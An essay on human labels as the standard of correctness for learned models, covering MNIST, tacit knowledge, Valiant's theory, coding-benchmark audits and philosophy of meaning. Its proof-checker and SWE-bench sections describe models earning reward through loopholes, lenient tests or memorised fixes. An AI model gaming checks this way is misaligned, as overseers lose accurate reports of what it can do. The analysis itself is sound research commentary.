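# Human agreement as the standard of correctness for learned models, and whether brain similarity explains it

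## What it means for a learned model to agree with people

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose adjustable numbers a computer has set by fitting examples. Programs that read handwriting, name the objects in photographs or continue a piece of text are learned models. The people who build them rarely have an explicit specification, meaning a written rule or test that a computer could use to check an output without asking anyone. Instead, they have examples with answers attached, usually by people, and they call an output correct when it matches the answer that people gave or would have given. A model's human agreement is the share of cases on which its output matches people's judgement.

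### A network that reads digits

Handwritten digits are the usual teaching example. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, builds a small neural network, a program made of simple connected units, and fits it to images from a collection called MNIST. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers from 0.0 for white to 1.0 for black. Each image has an answer attached, called its label, which is a digit from 0 to 9. The network has ten output units, one per digit, and its answer is the digit whose unit has the highest value.

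A middle layer of 30 units sits between the pixels and the outputs. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds another number called its "bias" (unrelated to the inductive bias discussed below), and squeezes the total z into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The output units do the same with the middle layer's results. Training adjusts the weights and biases, of which this network has 23,860. It doesn't change the architecture, which consists of three layers of these sizes, with every unit feeding every unit in the next layer and no loops. The weights and biases start out random, so the network's initial answers are more or less random too.

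Training needs a quantity to push down, and that quantity is the objective. The textbook uses the quadratic cost

C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y(x) − a‖²

where n is the number of training images, a is the list of ten outputs for image x, and y(x) is the wanted list, with a 1 in the place of the labelled digit and 0 everywhere else. Suppose an image labelled 6 produces 0.9 at the unit for 6, 0.2 at the unit for 0 and nothing elsewhere. The squared distance from the wanted list is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and half of that, 0.025, is what the image adds to the sum. A perfect output adds nothing.

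The program then uses gradient descent: for each weight w, it calculates how the cost would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. The update is w → w − η ∂C/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The program estimates the slope from ten randomly chosen images at a time and goes through the whole collection thirty times. The builder wants the program to agree with people, but the program minimizes the cost as a substitute because the cost changes smoothly with the weights. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves the number of images the program gets right unchanged, so the program can't use that number to choose which way to move the weight.

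The training set is the 50,000 images used for fitting, and the test set is another 10,000 that are kept out of it. After its best pass, the network gave the labelled digit on 9,542 of the test images, or 95.42 per cent, and a version with 100 middle units reached 96.59 per cent. Both figures are the best of three runs, so they slightly overstate typical performance. Random guessing gets about 10 per cent, and a rule based only on how dark the image is gets 22.25 per cent. Accuracy also depends heavily on the details of training. With the step size cut from 3.0 to 0.001, the 100-unit network had reached only 21.42 per cent after thirty passes. By 2013 the best networks missed 21 of the 10,000 test images.

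A model generalises when it gives the wanted answer on inputs that were not among its training examples. The examples alone do not determine whether it will. Suppose no 7 in the training set has a bar through its stem. One rule that fits every training image counts a barred 7 as a 7, and another that fits equally well counts it as something else. Whatever makes a learner settle on one rule over the other is its inductive bias. The architecture, the objective, the step size and the random starting point may all contribute to it.

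### Where the labels come from

In the late 1980s the U.S. Census Bureau wanted machines to read its forms and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for data for comparing such machines, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025). NIST collected handwriting from Census field staff and, as a harder test, from 500 high school students in Maryland. The digits in MNIST come from these two groups.

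*Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) describes how the NIST characters were labeled. For the Census staff's writing, software cut each form into single characters and matched them, in order, to the text the writer was supposed to have written. The cutting often went wrong, so one laboratory worker spent about six months checking more than 300,000 characters one by one and confirming, changing or rejecting each label. For the students' writing, NIST tried a faster method. A recognition program proposed the labels, and people looked at screens of up to 1,024 characters that the program had put in the same class and marked the ones that did not belong.

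Wilkinson and his co-authors relied on readers' judgments to decide which character was correct, though they note that one could argue only the writer's intention should count. Their reason was practical. Writers swap characters when they copy, and sometimes write a wrong or ambiguous one on purpose, "for reasons that have to do with being human". But readers' judgments also vary with context. A checker may accept a shape as a 4 on a screen full of 4s and call the same shape a 9 when it stands alone. The NIST team drew four shapes that together can represent all ten digits. One can be read as a 1 or a 7, one as a 3 or a 5, one as a 4 or a 9, and one as a 0, 2, 6 or 8. They concluded that an accuracy figure for isolated characters is meaningless until people have read the same characters under the same conditions.

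Such cases are a small minority in MNIST. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people recognise essentially all of its digits. Still, the label on a doubtful 4 records somebody's decision, and no measurement of the ink would have settled it. This leaves the questions of why a human answer should be the measure of a correct output, and why a network gives the human answer on images it was not trained on.

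### Three kinds of agreement

The second question is easy to blur, because "the model agrees with people" can refer to any of these:

- agreement on the training examples;
- agreement on fresh examples from the same source;
- agreement on unfamiliar inputs, and in the pattern of errors and perceived similarities.

An explanation of one need not explain the others.

High agreement with the labels on the training examples shows little except that the training worked. Gradient descent reduces the gap between a model's outputs and the labels, and if it reduces the gap enough, the two match. *Neural network models and deep learning* (Kriegeskorte and Golan, 2019), a primer for biologists, explains that a network with a single middle layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if the layer has enough units, so it is unsurprising that suitable weights exist. A lookup table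 that paired each training image with its label would also score 100 per cent on those images, but it would be useless for any others.

A test set measures a model's agreement with people on new examples. Fitting the training labels does not guarantee that agreement, since many functions match those labels and differ everywhere else. The essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* says the big empirical surprise of the 2010s was that large networks generalise well. This is surprising because one would expect a function with more adjustable numbers than training examples to reproduce the examples and produce nonsense in between. Readers who commented on the essay disagreed about how well anyone understands why large networks generalise, and one argued that no existing theory predicts how a realistic network will behave on new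 inputs.

MNIST's training and test digits come from the same source by design. NIST's original training digits came from Census staff and its test digits from students, whose writing was much harder to read. The creators of MNIST wanted training and test sets that resembled each other, so they mixed the two groups. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the images back to their writers and found that the digits of 250 students went into the training set and those of the other 250 into the test set, with Census writing making up the rest of each. The usual test set of 10,000 is about half student writing. The rest comes from only 48 Census employees, whose writing is comparatively clean and adds little to error rates.

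MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000, which gave them examples from the same source that no researcher could have tuned a model against. A standard network with an error rate of 0.82 per cent on the usual test set had an error rate of 1.08 per cent on the recovered digits. The reconstruction does not seem to have caused the increase, because the error rate on reconstructed copies of the usual test images was 0.81 per cent. The network's agreement with human labels was therefore only slightly lower on the recovered digits, even after researchers had reused one small test set for twenty-five years.

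A model's agreement with people also depends on accidents in how the dataset was made. Because of a rounding error in the original processing, the average MNIST digit sits half a pixel off centre, which would make no difference to a person reading it. But Yadav and Bottou report that networks do substantially worse on the standard test set if their training images are centred correctly.

A model can therefore match people on new examples while relying on features that people ignore. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that must tell pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network that picked up traces of the camera could agree with people on nearly all such photographs without responding to the animal at all. Finding out whether it does this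 requires testing it on a different kind of input.

Golan and colleagues did this for digits. They took nine models trained on MNIST, where quite different models score almost perfectly, and built images on which pairs of models disagreed. To make model A see a 7 where model B sees a 3, for example, a program started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise a score. The score was the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for a 7, one minus A's probability for a 3, B's probability for a 3, and one minus B's probability for a 7. It is high only when A gives a high probability to 7 and a low one to 3, while B does the reverse. Whatever a person then answers, at least one of the models has failed to predict it.

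Thirty people looked at 720 of these images, mixed with 100 ordinary test digits, and rated how probable it was that each of the ten digits was present, with the option of giving every digit a zero. When both models in a pair had learned only to map images to labels, the resulting images were often meaningless to people, although each network confidently reported a digit. Adding pictures of things other than digits to one network's training set did not fix this. Some of the other models did much better, but none fully accounted for the human ratings. Because the images were built to provoke disagreement, they can't be used to estimate how often a network would disagree with people in ordinary use. But the results show that a network can agree with people almost perfectly on new examples and still disagree grossly with them on other images.

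Models and people can also differ on familiar material while being equally accurate. Two judges who each misread five images in a hundred may misread the same five or have no errors in common. *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* draws on an experiment in which 60 people named easy and difficult noisy digits, with instructions that stressed either speed or accuracy. Two network models were right about as often as the people, with no statistically significant difference. Yet *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* reports that people shown the same image several times vary their answers more than one of these networks, RTNet, which is meant to model human perceptual decisions.

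Such a percentage also doesn't measure perceived similarity. To most readers a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, which is why one of the four NIST shapes can pass for either a 4 or a 9. A network might name every clear digit correctly even if its internal responses to 4s and 0s are nearly the same, differing just enough to produce different answers. For reasons like this, Kriegeskorte and Golan recommend comparing networks with people on their errors and reaction times for particular images, and comparing the internal activity an image produces in a network with the activity it produces in a brain.

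Fitting the training examples explains why a model agrees with people on those examples, whatever its architecture, so the competing explanations are about why models also agree with people on new inputs. According to the brain-similarity explanation, they agree because the models' architecture resembles that of the human brain. If this is right, the resemblance gives models and people a similar inductive bias, so they reach the same answer when the training examples are consistent with several.

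## Writing down a rule versus supplying examples

For some tasks, a programmer can state exactly what a correct output is, so nobody needs to supply labels. When a program sorts a list of numbers, for example, the output is correct if no number is smaller than the one before it and every number appears as many times in the output as in the input. These two conditions are an explicit specification. A computer can check any output against them by comparing neighbours and counting, even for a list that nobody has sorted before.

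The specification needs both conditions. Given the list 3, 1, 2, 1, a program that always returns an empty list meets the condition on order, and a program that returns the list unchanged meets the condition on contents. The words "each the same number of times" are also needed, because 1, 2, 3 would pass without them. Any of the many sorting methods programmers know will do, since the specification leaves the method open.

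A rule for handwritten 7s is harder to write. A first attempt might require a horizontal stroke at the top, joined at its right end to a longer stroke that runs down and to the left. Many 7s fit, but some writers put a bar through the stem, start the top stroke with a small hook, round off the corner so that the two strokes run together, or lift the pen and leave a gap. The programmer can add a clause for each variation, but clauses that let in more 7s also let in other characters. A 1 with a long flag, for example, has much the same two strokes at slightly different angles. If the rule allows a top stroke within 20 degrees of horizontal, it will exclude the 7s of someone whose writing slopes steeply and include some people's 1s. Changing the limit reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

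The words in the rule also need definitions. The program receives 784 brightness values, and none of them marks where a stroke begins. Before it can measure an angle, it needs a definition of "stroke" that works for thick pens, faint ink and smudges.

The programmer knows that the rule fails on a barred 7 because people read it as a 7. The programmer is therefore checking the rule against readers' judgments, and a rule that passed in every case would describe how people read. By contrast, checking whether 1, 1, 2, 3 is in order doesn't require consulting readers.

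### Skills that people cannot put into words

Readers probably can't tell us much about how they do it, for reasons Michael Polanyi gave in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966). He wrote that people can pick out a face they know from a million others but usually can't say how. On his account, a person recognises a whole by relying on many clues without attending to them, which he called tacit knowing. Nobody can directly experience some of these clues, such as the contraction of the eye muscles.

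Polanyi drew on how universities teach such skills. Medical students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Students learn to identify diseases, rocks and plants by working with specimens in practical classes, because words and pictures aren't enough to teach the skill. By the end, they can identify the specimens but can't explain how any better than their teachers could. This is much like training a network on labelled images, where it gets a series of cases, each with its name.

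Polanyi also cited an experiment that the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary published in 1949. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they could not identify which syllables those were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 but, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960.

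Polanyi's best-known example is the bicycle. To correct a lean of angle a, a cyclist has to steer towards the side of the lean along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/a, where v is the speed. Memorising this doesn't help anyone stay upright. But a rule may exist even though the people with the skill don't know it, and a machine may be able to use a formula that is useless to a person. An engineer can derive the bicycle formula from mechanics without asking cyclists. A rule for reading handwriting can't be derived this way, because it has to match the readers' own judgement. So people's inability to state their rules hinders a programmer most when those people's judgement is the standard of correctness.

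Builders of expert systems ran into the obstacle in practice in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system is a program that stores specialists' knowledge explicitly, often as rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion". Two famous examples from Stanford were DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and MYCIN, which gave advice on bacterial infections. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) lists acquiring experts' knowledge among the important problems in designing such systems. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by builders of these systems, defines this acquisition as both a transfer and a transformation of expertise. The problem first arose when builders separated knowledge of the subject from the code that used it. Programmers could no longer bury the knowledge in the code, so somebody had to get it out of a specialist, a textbook or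 a database and put it into a form the program could use.

Programmers sometimes succeeded in writing down the rules. Feigenbaum's paper describes systems that performed at the level of experts in scientific and medical inference. Chemistry and medicine were probably favourable cases, because both have textbooks and their practitioners have to justify conclusions to one another, so much of the reasoning was already in words. People rarely have to justify reading a digit as a 7, so less of that reasoning has probably been put into words.

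### Valiant's definition of learning

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) expressed the contrast between rules and examples mathematically. He counted a program as learned if the learner acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. His example of such a human skill was recognising familiar objects such as tables, and he remarked that people find it hard to say what procedure they use.

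Valiant had to stop the teacher from encoding the program in the examples. A teacher who could choose the order of the examples and repeat them could use two of them as 0 and 1 and spell out the whole program in binary. In his main set-up, therefore, examples occur at random, with fixed but arbitrary probabilities. The learner may also be able to ask an "oracle" whether a given case is an example of the concept. Valiant noted that a human expert or a database of past observations could serve as the oracle.

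A learner that depends on random examples can be unlucky in two ways. Rare cases may never turn up, so it can't be expected to get everything right. And the whole sample may be freakish, so it can't be expected to succeed every time. Valiant's definition tolerates both, up to limits set by an adjustable number h. A class of concepts is learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every concept in the class and every probability distribution over the examples, produces with probability at least 1 − 1/h a program that

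- never answers yes when the right answer is no, and
- wrongly answers no on at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples, counted by how often they occur.

The number of steps may grow no faster than a polynomial in h, in the size of the program to be learned and in the number of variables, which rules out a learner that tries every possible program. With h = 100, at least 99 runs in 100 (the confidence) must end with a program that misses no more than 1 per cent of the positive cases (the error tolerance). Valiant used one number for both to keep the results simple, and said that two separate numbers would be more precise. The ban on false positives suited the concepts he was studying, and he also described a version that tolerates some.

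Suppose a concept joins yes-or-no features with "and", such as "has legs and has a flat top". The learner starts by treating every feature and its opposite as required, then crosses out any requirement that a positive example fails to meet. It never crosses out a true requirement, because every positive example meets all of those. Its rule therefore starts far too strict and loosens as examples come in, and it can only err by rejecting something that belongs. A false requirement survives a long run of examples only if nearly all positive cases happen to meet it, so it rarely causes a mistake.

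Valiant used an urn of marbles to show how many examples are enough. Suppose the urn holds S kinds of marble in unknown proportions, and someone wants a probability of at least 1 − 1/h that the kinds they draw make up all but 1/h of the urn. He proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where ln is the natural logarithm. For ten kinds and h = 100, this is 200 × (10 + 4.6), or about 2,920 draws, whatever the proportions. But if every marble is of a different kind, the learner can infer almost nothing about the rest from a small sample. The learner therefore needs some limit on the variety, which can't be inferred from the marbles already drawn.

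Valiant's guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, because he measured errors with the same probabilities that produced the examples. It doesn't cover inputs like those Golan and colleagues built to make digit networks disagree. He also proved learnability only for three classes of fairly simple logical formulas, and he had a reason from cryptography to think that many other functions can't be learned. If a learner could work out any easily computed function from examples, it could work out a cipher from messages and their encrypted versions, so no easily computed cipher would be safe. Valiant's theorems don't show that "what readers call a 7" belongs to a learnable class; we know from experiments that networks learn it.

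### What the builder still specifies

The builder of the digit network did not write a rule for recognizing 7s, but still had to choose the labelled images, the objective, the architecture and when to stop training, which was after thirty passes through the images. The stopping point matters because a network that learns slowly may still be nearly useless when training ends, as happened with the 100-unit network that used a tiny step size.

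The objective means little on its own. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* makes this point by asking what the mean squared error is an error of. The same formula would work for letters or photographs of shoes, and only the labelled images make it about digits. One commenter on the essay replied that some writers already include the data in what they call the "loss", another name for the objective, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. On either usage, the builder has to supply both the formula and the labelled images.

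These choices, along with the step size and the random starting numbers, are precise enough for another programmer to repeat the training and get essentially the same network, but they don't specify what a correct reading of a digit is. If a clerk had swapped the labels 1 and 7 throughout the training set, the program would run as before, the training error would fall as before, and the finished network would call nearly every 7 a 1. Checking that the training had followed its instructions wouldn't reveal the fault, because somebody would have to look at the images to notice it.

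When people train a model by example, they specify a process and let the labels supply the answers. They don't have to state the concept, but they still have to convey it through the examples. Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* that people underestimate how complex their concepts are, and so underestimate how hard it is to describe them or convey them by examples.

### Tests and proof checkers as sources of reward

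Explicit checks have returned in the training of language models, which learn to continue a piece of text. Developers first fit a model to a large amount of human writing. Later, they can give it problems that can be checked automatically. Code may be checked with unit tests, short programs that run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Mathematics may be checked against a known final answer or with a proof checker, a program that confirms that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The model makes many attempts at each problem, without needing a human-written solution to imitate. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar attempts more probable.

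In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described this kind of training as that year's major new stage. He wrote that models trained on such rewards develop problem-solving strategies, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations, without being shown them.

In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy wrote that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer could take over a task was whether the task followed a routine that someone could write down, as typing and bookkeeping did. He calls programs written by hand "Software 1.0". He uses "Software 2.0", the title of his 2017 essay, for programs that people obtain by writing an objective and letting gradient descent search for a network that does well on it. For these programs, he thinks the best predictor is whether the task is verifiable, meaning that a new attempt can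 start afresh, many attempts are possible, and an automatic process can reward each one. If a task meets all these conditions, a model can practise it, possibly until it is better than the top experts. Otherwise, developers have to rely on weaker means such as imitation, or hope that the model generalises.

Karpathy uses "specify" to mean writing out the steps that produce an answer. The explicit specification of a sorted list is nearer to what he calls verifying, since it determines whether an output is right but leaves the steps open. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a sudoku that may take an evening to solve takes a minute to check once completed. But Karpathy uses "verifiable" more broadly, to include objectives such as classification accuracy. A computer can calculate accuracy automatically, but for handwritten digits it needs images that somebody has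 labelled.

### Two audits of coding tests

A set of tests is an explicit specification, but its author may have left something out or included something irrelevant. OpenAI has measured how often this happens in two well-known collections of programming problems.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check the change. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others make sure the change hasn't broken anything else. The model solves a problem only if every test passes. Many of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

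OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500 problems, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests would fail working solutions over details of how they were written. In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered behaviour that the description never mentioned. The other 5.1 per cent had assorted faults.

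One narrow case comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to add type information to diagrams. The original programmer happened to write a function called get_annotation for this, and the tests import it by name, so a model that solves the problem but chooses another name fails. A case of the other kind comes from sympy, a program for algebra. The original change fixed three faults in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one.

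OpenAI's audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, are faulty, even though three experts had approved each of them. The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole collection, because OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of trouble. The audit would also tend to miss overly lenient tests, because the sample left out problems that o3 solved every time.

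Narrow tests also require an odd kind of human agreement. A model can pass the pylint tests only by matching a name that one programmer chose, and having seen the original code helps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's working notes contained a reference to the release in which the project had added a setting that the tests required but the description left out. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

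OpenAI therefore recommended another collection, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 were broken, or 27.4 per cent of the collection. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

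Besides strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, the reviewers this time found tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. The published pass rate also suggests that incomplete fixes can pass. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and the best model fails only 19.7 per cent of all tasks, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

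OpenAI sells models that these collections grade, so it has some interest in blaming the tests for failures, although the second audit casts doubt on passes as well. Engineers and agents reviewed the same tests and code but reached different totals, because calling a test unfair requires deciding what a reasonable programmer would have understood from the description. OpenAI explains that the descriptions and tests were originally written for colleagues, often during long exchanges, and to check one particular change. Those colleagues could fill in what the text left out. Polanyi similarly observed that someone who has learned a driving manual by heart but never seen a car must still work out which objects the words refer to.

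### What a proof checker leaves to a reader

A proof checker can verify a program's behavior on every possible input, whereas unit tests try only a few chosen ones. If the checker works properly, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement. But somebody had to write that statement, and it may not match what they meant. In the sorting example, suppose the statement requires only that the output be in order. A model could then earn the full reward by submitting a program that always returns an empty list, along with a valid proof that its output is always in order.

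In pure mathematics too, a formal statement can differ from what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might formalize it as "for every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most 2." A human reader assumes that p and q are different, but under the formal statement they can be equal. The statement is then equivalent to there being infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. A proof checker would rightly accept Euclid's argument as a proof of the statement, and only a reader who knows the conjecture would notice that the statement doesn't express it.

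Writing a second formal statement to check the first would not remove the difficulty, since somebody would then have to judge the second. But a person has to judge each statement only once, and that judgement covers every proof of it that any model submits. Labels for handwritten digits can't be checked this way, because nobody has a statement of what a 7 is that a reader could approve in advance.

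## Why human judgement usually decides, and when something else does

If every competent reader takes a handwritten character for a 7, it is hard to see what could show that they are all wrong. Weather forecasts are different, because even if every forecaster predicts rain tomorrow, a dry day will show that they were wrong. A builder can collect labels for both tasks, and training treats the labels alike, but human judgement seems to determine the correct answer only for the handwritten character.

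Judgement has a constitutive role for the handwritten 7, meaning that it makes the answer correct. The same goes for whether a remark is polite, a joke is funny or an object looks like a chair. For the forecast, judgement has an evidential role, meaning that it is a sign, possibly a very good one, of a fact that would be the same whatever anyone thought. Whether a tumour is malignant and whether a statement about the date of a battle is true are facts of the same kind. Judgement's role is evidential if all the suitable judges could look carefully, agree and still be mistaken, and constitutive if they could not.

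Individual labels can be wrong in either role. A tired labeller may press the wrong key, or may not know the idiom that makes a remark rude. These count as mistakes because the same person would answer differently if rested or better informed. The constitutive role rules out only mistakes that all suitable judges would keep making under good conditions.

The same image can raise both kinds of question. If the writer of one of the NIST characters intended a 4 but every reader sees a 9, then 9 is the correct answer to "what does this look like?" The readers' judgement is only evidence of what the writer meant, and in this case it is wrong.

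The roles also differ in what a builder gains from asking more people. If the builder wants to know whether people find a remark polite, a thousand answers give a better estimate than ten. Asking a thousand radiologists about an X-ray also gives a better estimate of what radiologists think of it, but if their training leads them all to overlook the same sign, the estimate will converge on the wrong diagnosis. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another, with nothing independent to test either, to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

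### "Smiling" and "toxic"

Many labels mix the two roles. A photograph labelled "smiling" raises at least three questions. The first is whether the corners of the mouth turn up, which a program could measure from the geometry of the face. The second is whether the face looks like a smiling face, which is up to the people who see it. Wittgenstein remarks that describing a facial expression does not consist in giving the measurements of the face. The third is whether the person is happy, and every viewer could get this wrong, because people also smile out of politeness or embarrassment. If a shop trains a model on "smiling" labels and then uses it to measure how happy its customers are, human judgement moves from the constitutive role to the evidential one, even though the labels stay the same.

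The purpose of the label matters too. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and then to reward more powerful machines for producing it. For that purpose, nobody would want a microscopic model of a smiling face to count as a smile. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Human judgement determines the correct label in both cases, but people are answering different questions, so labels from the art project could be wrong for the happiness project.

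Whether a mushroom is toxic does not depend on human agreement. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used dataset that divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous, with labels from a field guide to North American species. Its creator put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and did not record which ones they were. If a model classifies one of these mushrooms as edible, its output will not match the label but may be correct.

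Human judgement only partly settles whether an online comment is toxic. Perspective, a Google service that rates comments, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Rudeness depends on how people take the comment, so human judgement decides that part. Whether people are likely to leave is a prediction, which a website could test by looking at who left. Regulars on a forum may stay through insults that outsiders find shocking but leave over a courteous comment, so the two answers can differ. A labeller gives a single answer to both questions. When a model's rating differs from that answer, its builder has to decide which part of the definition matters before calling the difference an error.

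### Wittgenstein on agreement

The best-known argument that correctness depends on agreement comes from a few short passages of the *Investigations*, which Williams (2024) discusses one by one in *The Bridge from Language to Mind*. The passages start from the question of how someone who hears the word "red" knows which colour to pick out. Saying that he picks the colour whose image comes to mind doesn't explain this, because he would then have to know that the image is of red.

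Wittgenstein later imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man can't define the sign, and the sensation has no outward expression that others could notice. If he writes "S" next month for a slightly different sensation, nothing distinguishes remembering the sign correctly from only seeming to remember it. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about being right here. Other speakers check our use of ordinary words, though philosophers still dispute whether Wittgenstein thought that only a community could provide such a check.

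In section 241, Wittgenstein raises the objection that this lets human agreement decide what is true and what is false. He replies, as Williams explains it, that people agree in the language they use, and that the things they say in that language are true or false. He calls this agreement in "form of life", meaning a shared way of acting and talking, rather than agreement in opinions.

Section 242 adds that speakers have to agree in judgements as well as in definitions. Two people who define "red" in the same words don't mean the same thing by it if one applies it to tomatoes and the other to grass. Wittgenstein compares this with measurement. If people who measured the same table with the same ruler kept getting wildly different results, there would be no such thing as measuring its length. But their agreement doesn't determine how long the table is.

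These passages make it plausible that a label has a meaning only where people already use the word in much the same way, but they don't show that "correct" means whatever people agree on. "Malignant" also depends on shared usage, since pathologists have to apply the word to mostly the same cells. Showing that human judgement makes something polite, rather than just being evidence that it is, would take a separate argument.

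Theories of response-dependent concepts offer one. A concept is response-dependent if whether it applies to a thing depends on how certain people respond to the thing. The usual formula is:

x is C if and only if suitable people, under suitable conditions, would judge that x is C.

The formula alone doesn't distinguish the two roles. Careful people with good instruments would judge a tile to be square if and only if it is square. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the philosopher Crispin Wright separates the cases with a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or are the acts pious because the gods love them? People judge the tile to be square because it is square, but it is at least plausible that a joke is funny because suitable people would find it funny.

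The word "suitable" causes a difficulty. If it means whatever people and conditions produce the right answer, the formula is trivially true of every concept. We therefore have to specify the judges without mentioning the right answer. For colours, they can be people with normal vision in daylight. For politeness, they might be speakers of one dialect, people of a certain age, or the person the remark was addressed to. A builder who hires labellers and writes their instructions makes this choice, often without discussing it. Högberg and colleagues recall that the developers who trained a version of the language model GPT-3 on people's preferences used 40 contractors and warned that the group was clearly not representative of everyone the model would affect.

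### Putnam on "gold"

Hilary Putnam argued, most fully in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), that for some words even a whole community's agreement can't make an answer correct. Most people can't tell gold from a good imitation, but they can still use the word "gold" because they rely on jewellers and chemists who can test for it. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

The experts can be wrong too. On Putnam's account, "gold" refers to certain samples and to anything else with the same composition. People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew what that composition was. If everyone in the time of Archimedes, including goldsmiths, had called some alloy gold because they had no test to distinguish the two, they would all have been mistaken. A model trained on the goldsmiths' labels could match their judgements in every case and still misclassify the alloy.

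The argument works best for what philosophers call natural kinds, which Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes as concepts that exist in the world independently of human goals. The chemical elements are the standard examples. Other words fit less neatly. For example, Putnam noted that people use "jade" for two different minerals. A chemist can find out which mineral a stone is made of, but both count as jade only because people call them that.

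Politeness doesn't seem to have a hidden composition that everyone could be wrong about, so Putnam can be right about words like "gold" and the defenders of response-dependence can be right about words like "polite". Putnam can also accept what Wittgenstein says about shared use, since chemists couldn't have discovered what gold is unless people had already been applying the word to much the same samples.

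### Labels as the only check available

Builders usually choose human labels for practical reasons, such as cost, rather than philosophical ones. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries confirmed whether a given thing appeared in an image. Expert labels cost more; Högberg and colleagues mention neurologists who spent hours painting regions onto brain scans. But expert labels are usually cheaper and quicker than checking the answer by surgery, or by waiting a year to see what happens to a patient.

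Another reason is that people will use the output. A program that describes photographs is useful if its descriptions make sense to readers, so their judgement is a sensible standard. Often there is also no other way to check the output.

Only the point about users suggests that human judgement makes an answer correct, rather than being evidence that it is. Whether a tumour is malignant doesn't depend on a radiologist's opinion, even when a biopsy would be too expensive and that opinion is the best evidence available. The vocabulary of machine learning makes this easy to forget. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) defines "ground truth" in its general sense as information known to be true from objective evidence. In AI, the term refers to the data that teach a model its answers, whatever their source.

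The same researchers had watched a hospital run into this problem. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent eleven months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers, themselves radiologists, considered five AI tools. The developers reported accuracy as an AUC, which is 1 if a tool ranks every diseased case above every healthy one and about 0.5 if it guesses. A tool that estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays had scored 0.989. One that looked for cancer in mammograms had scored 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists.

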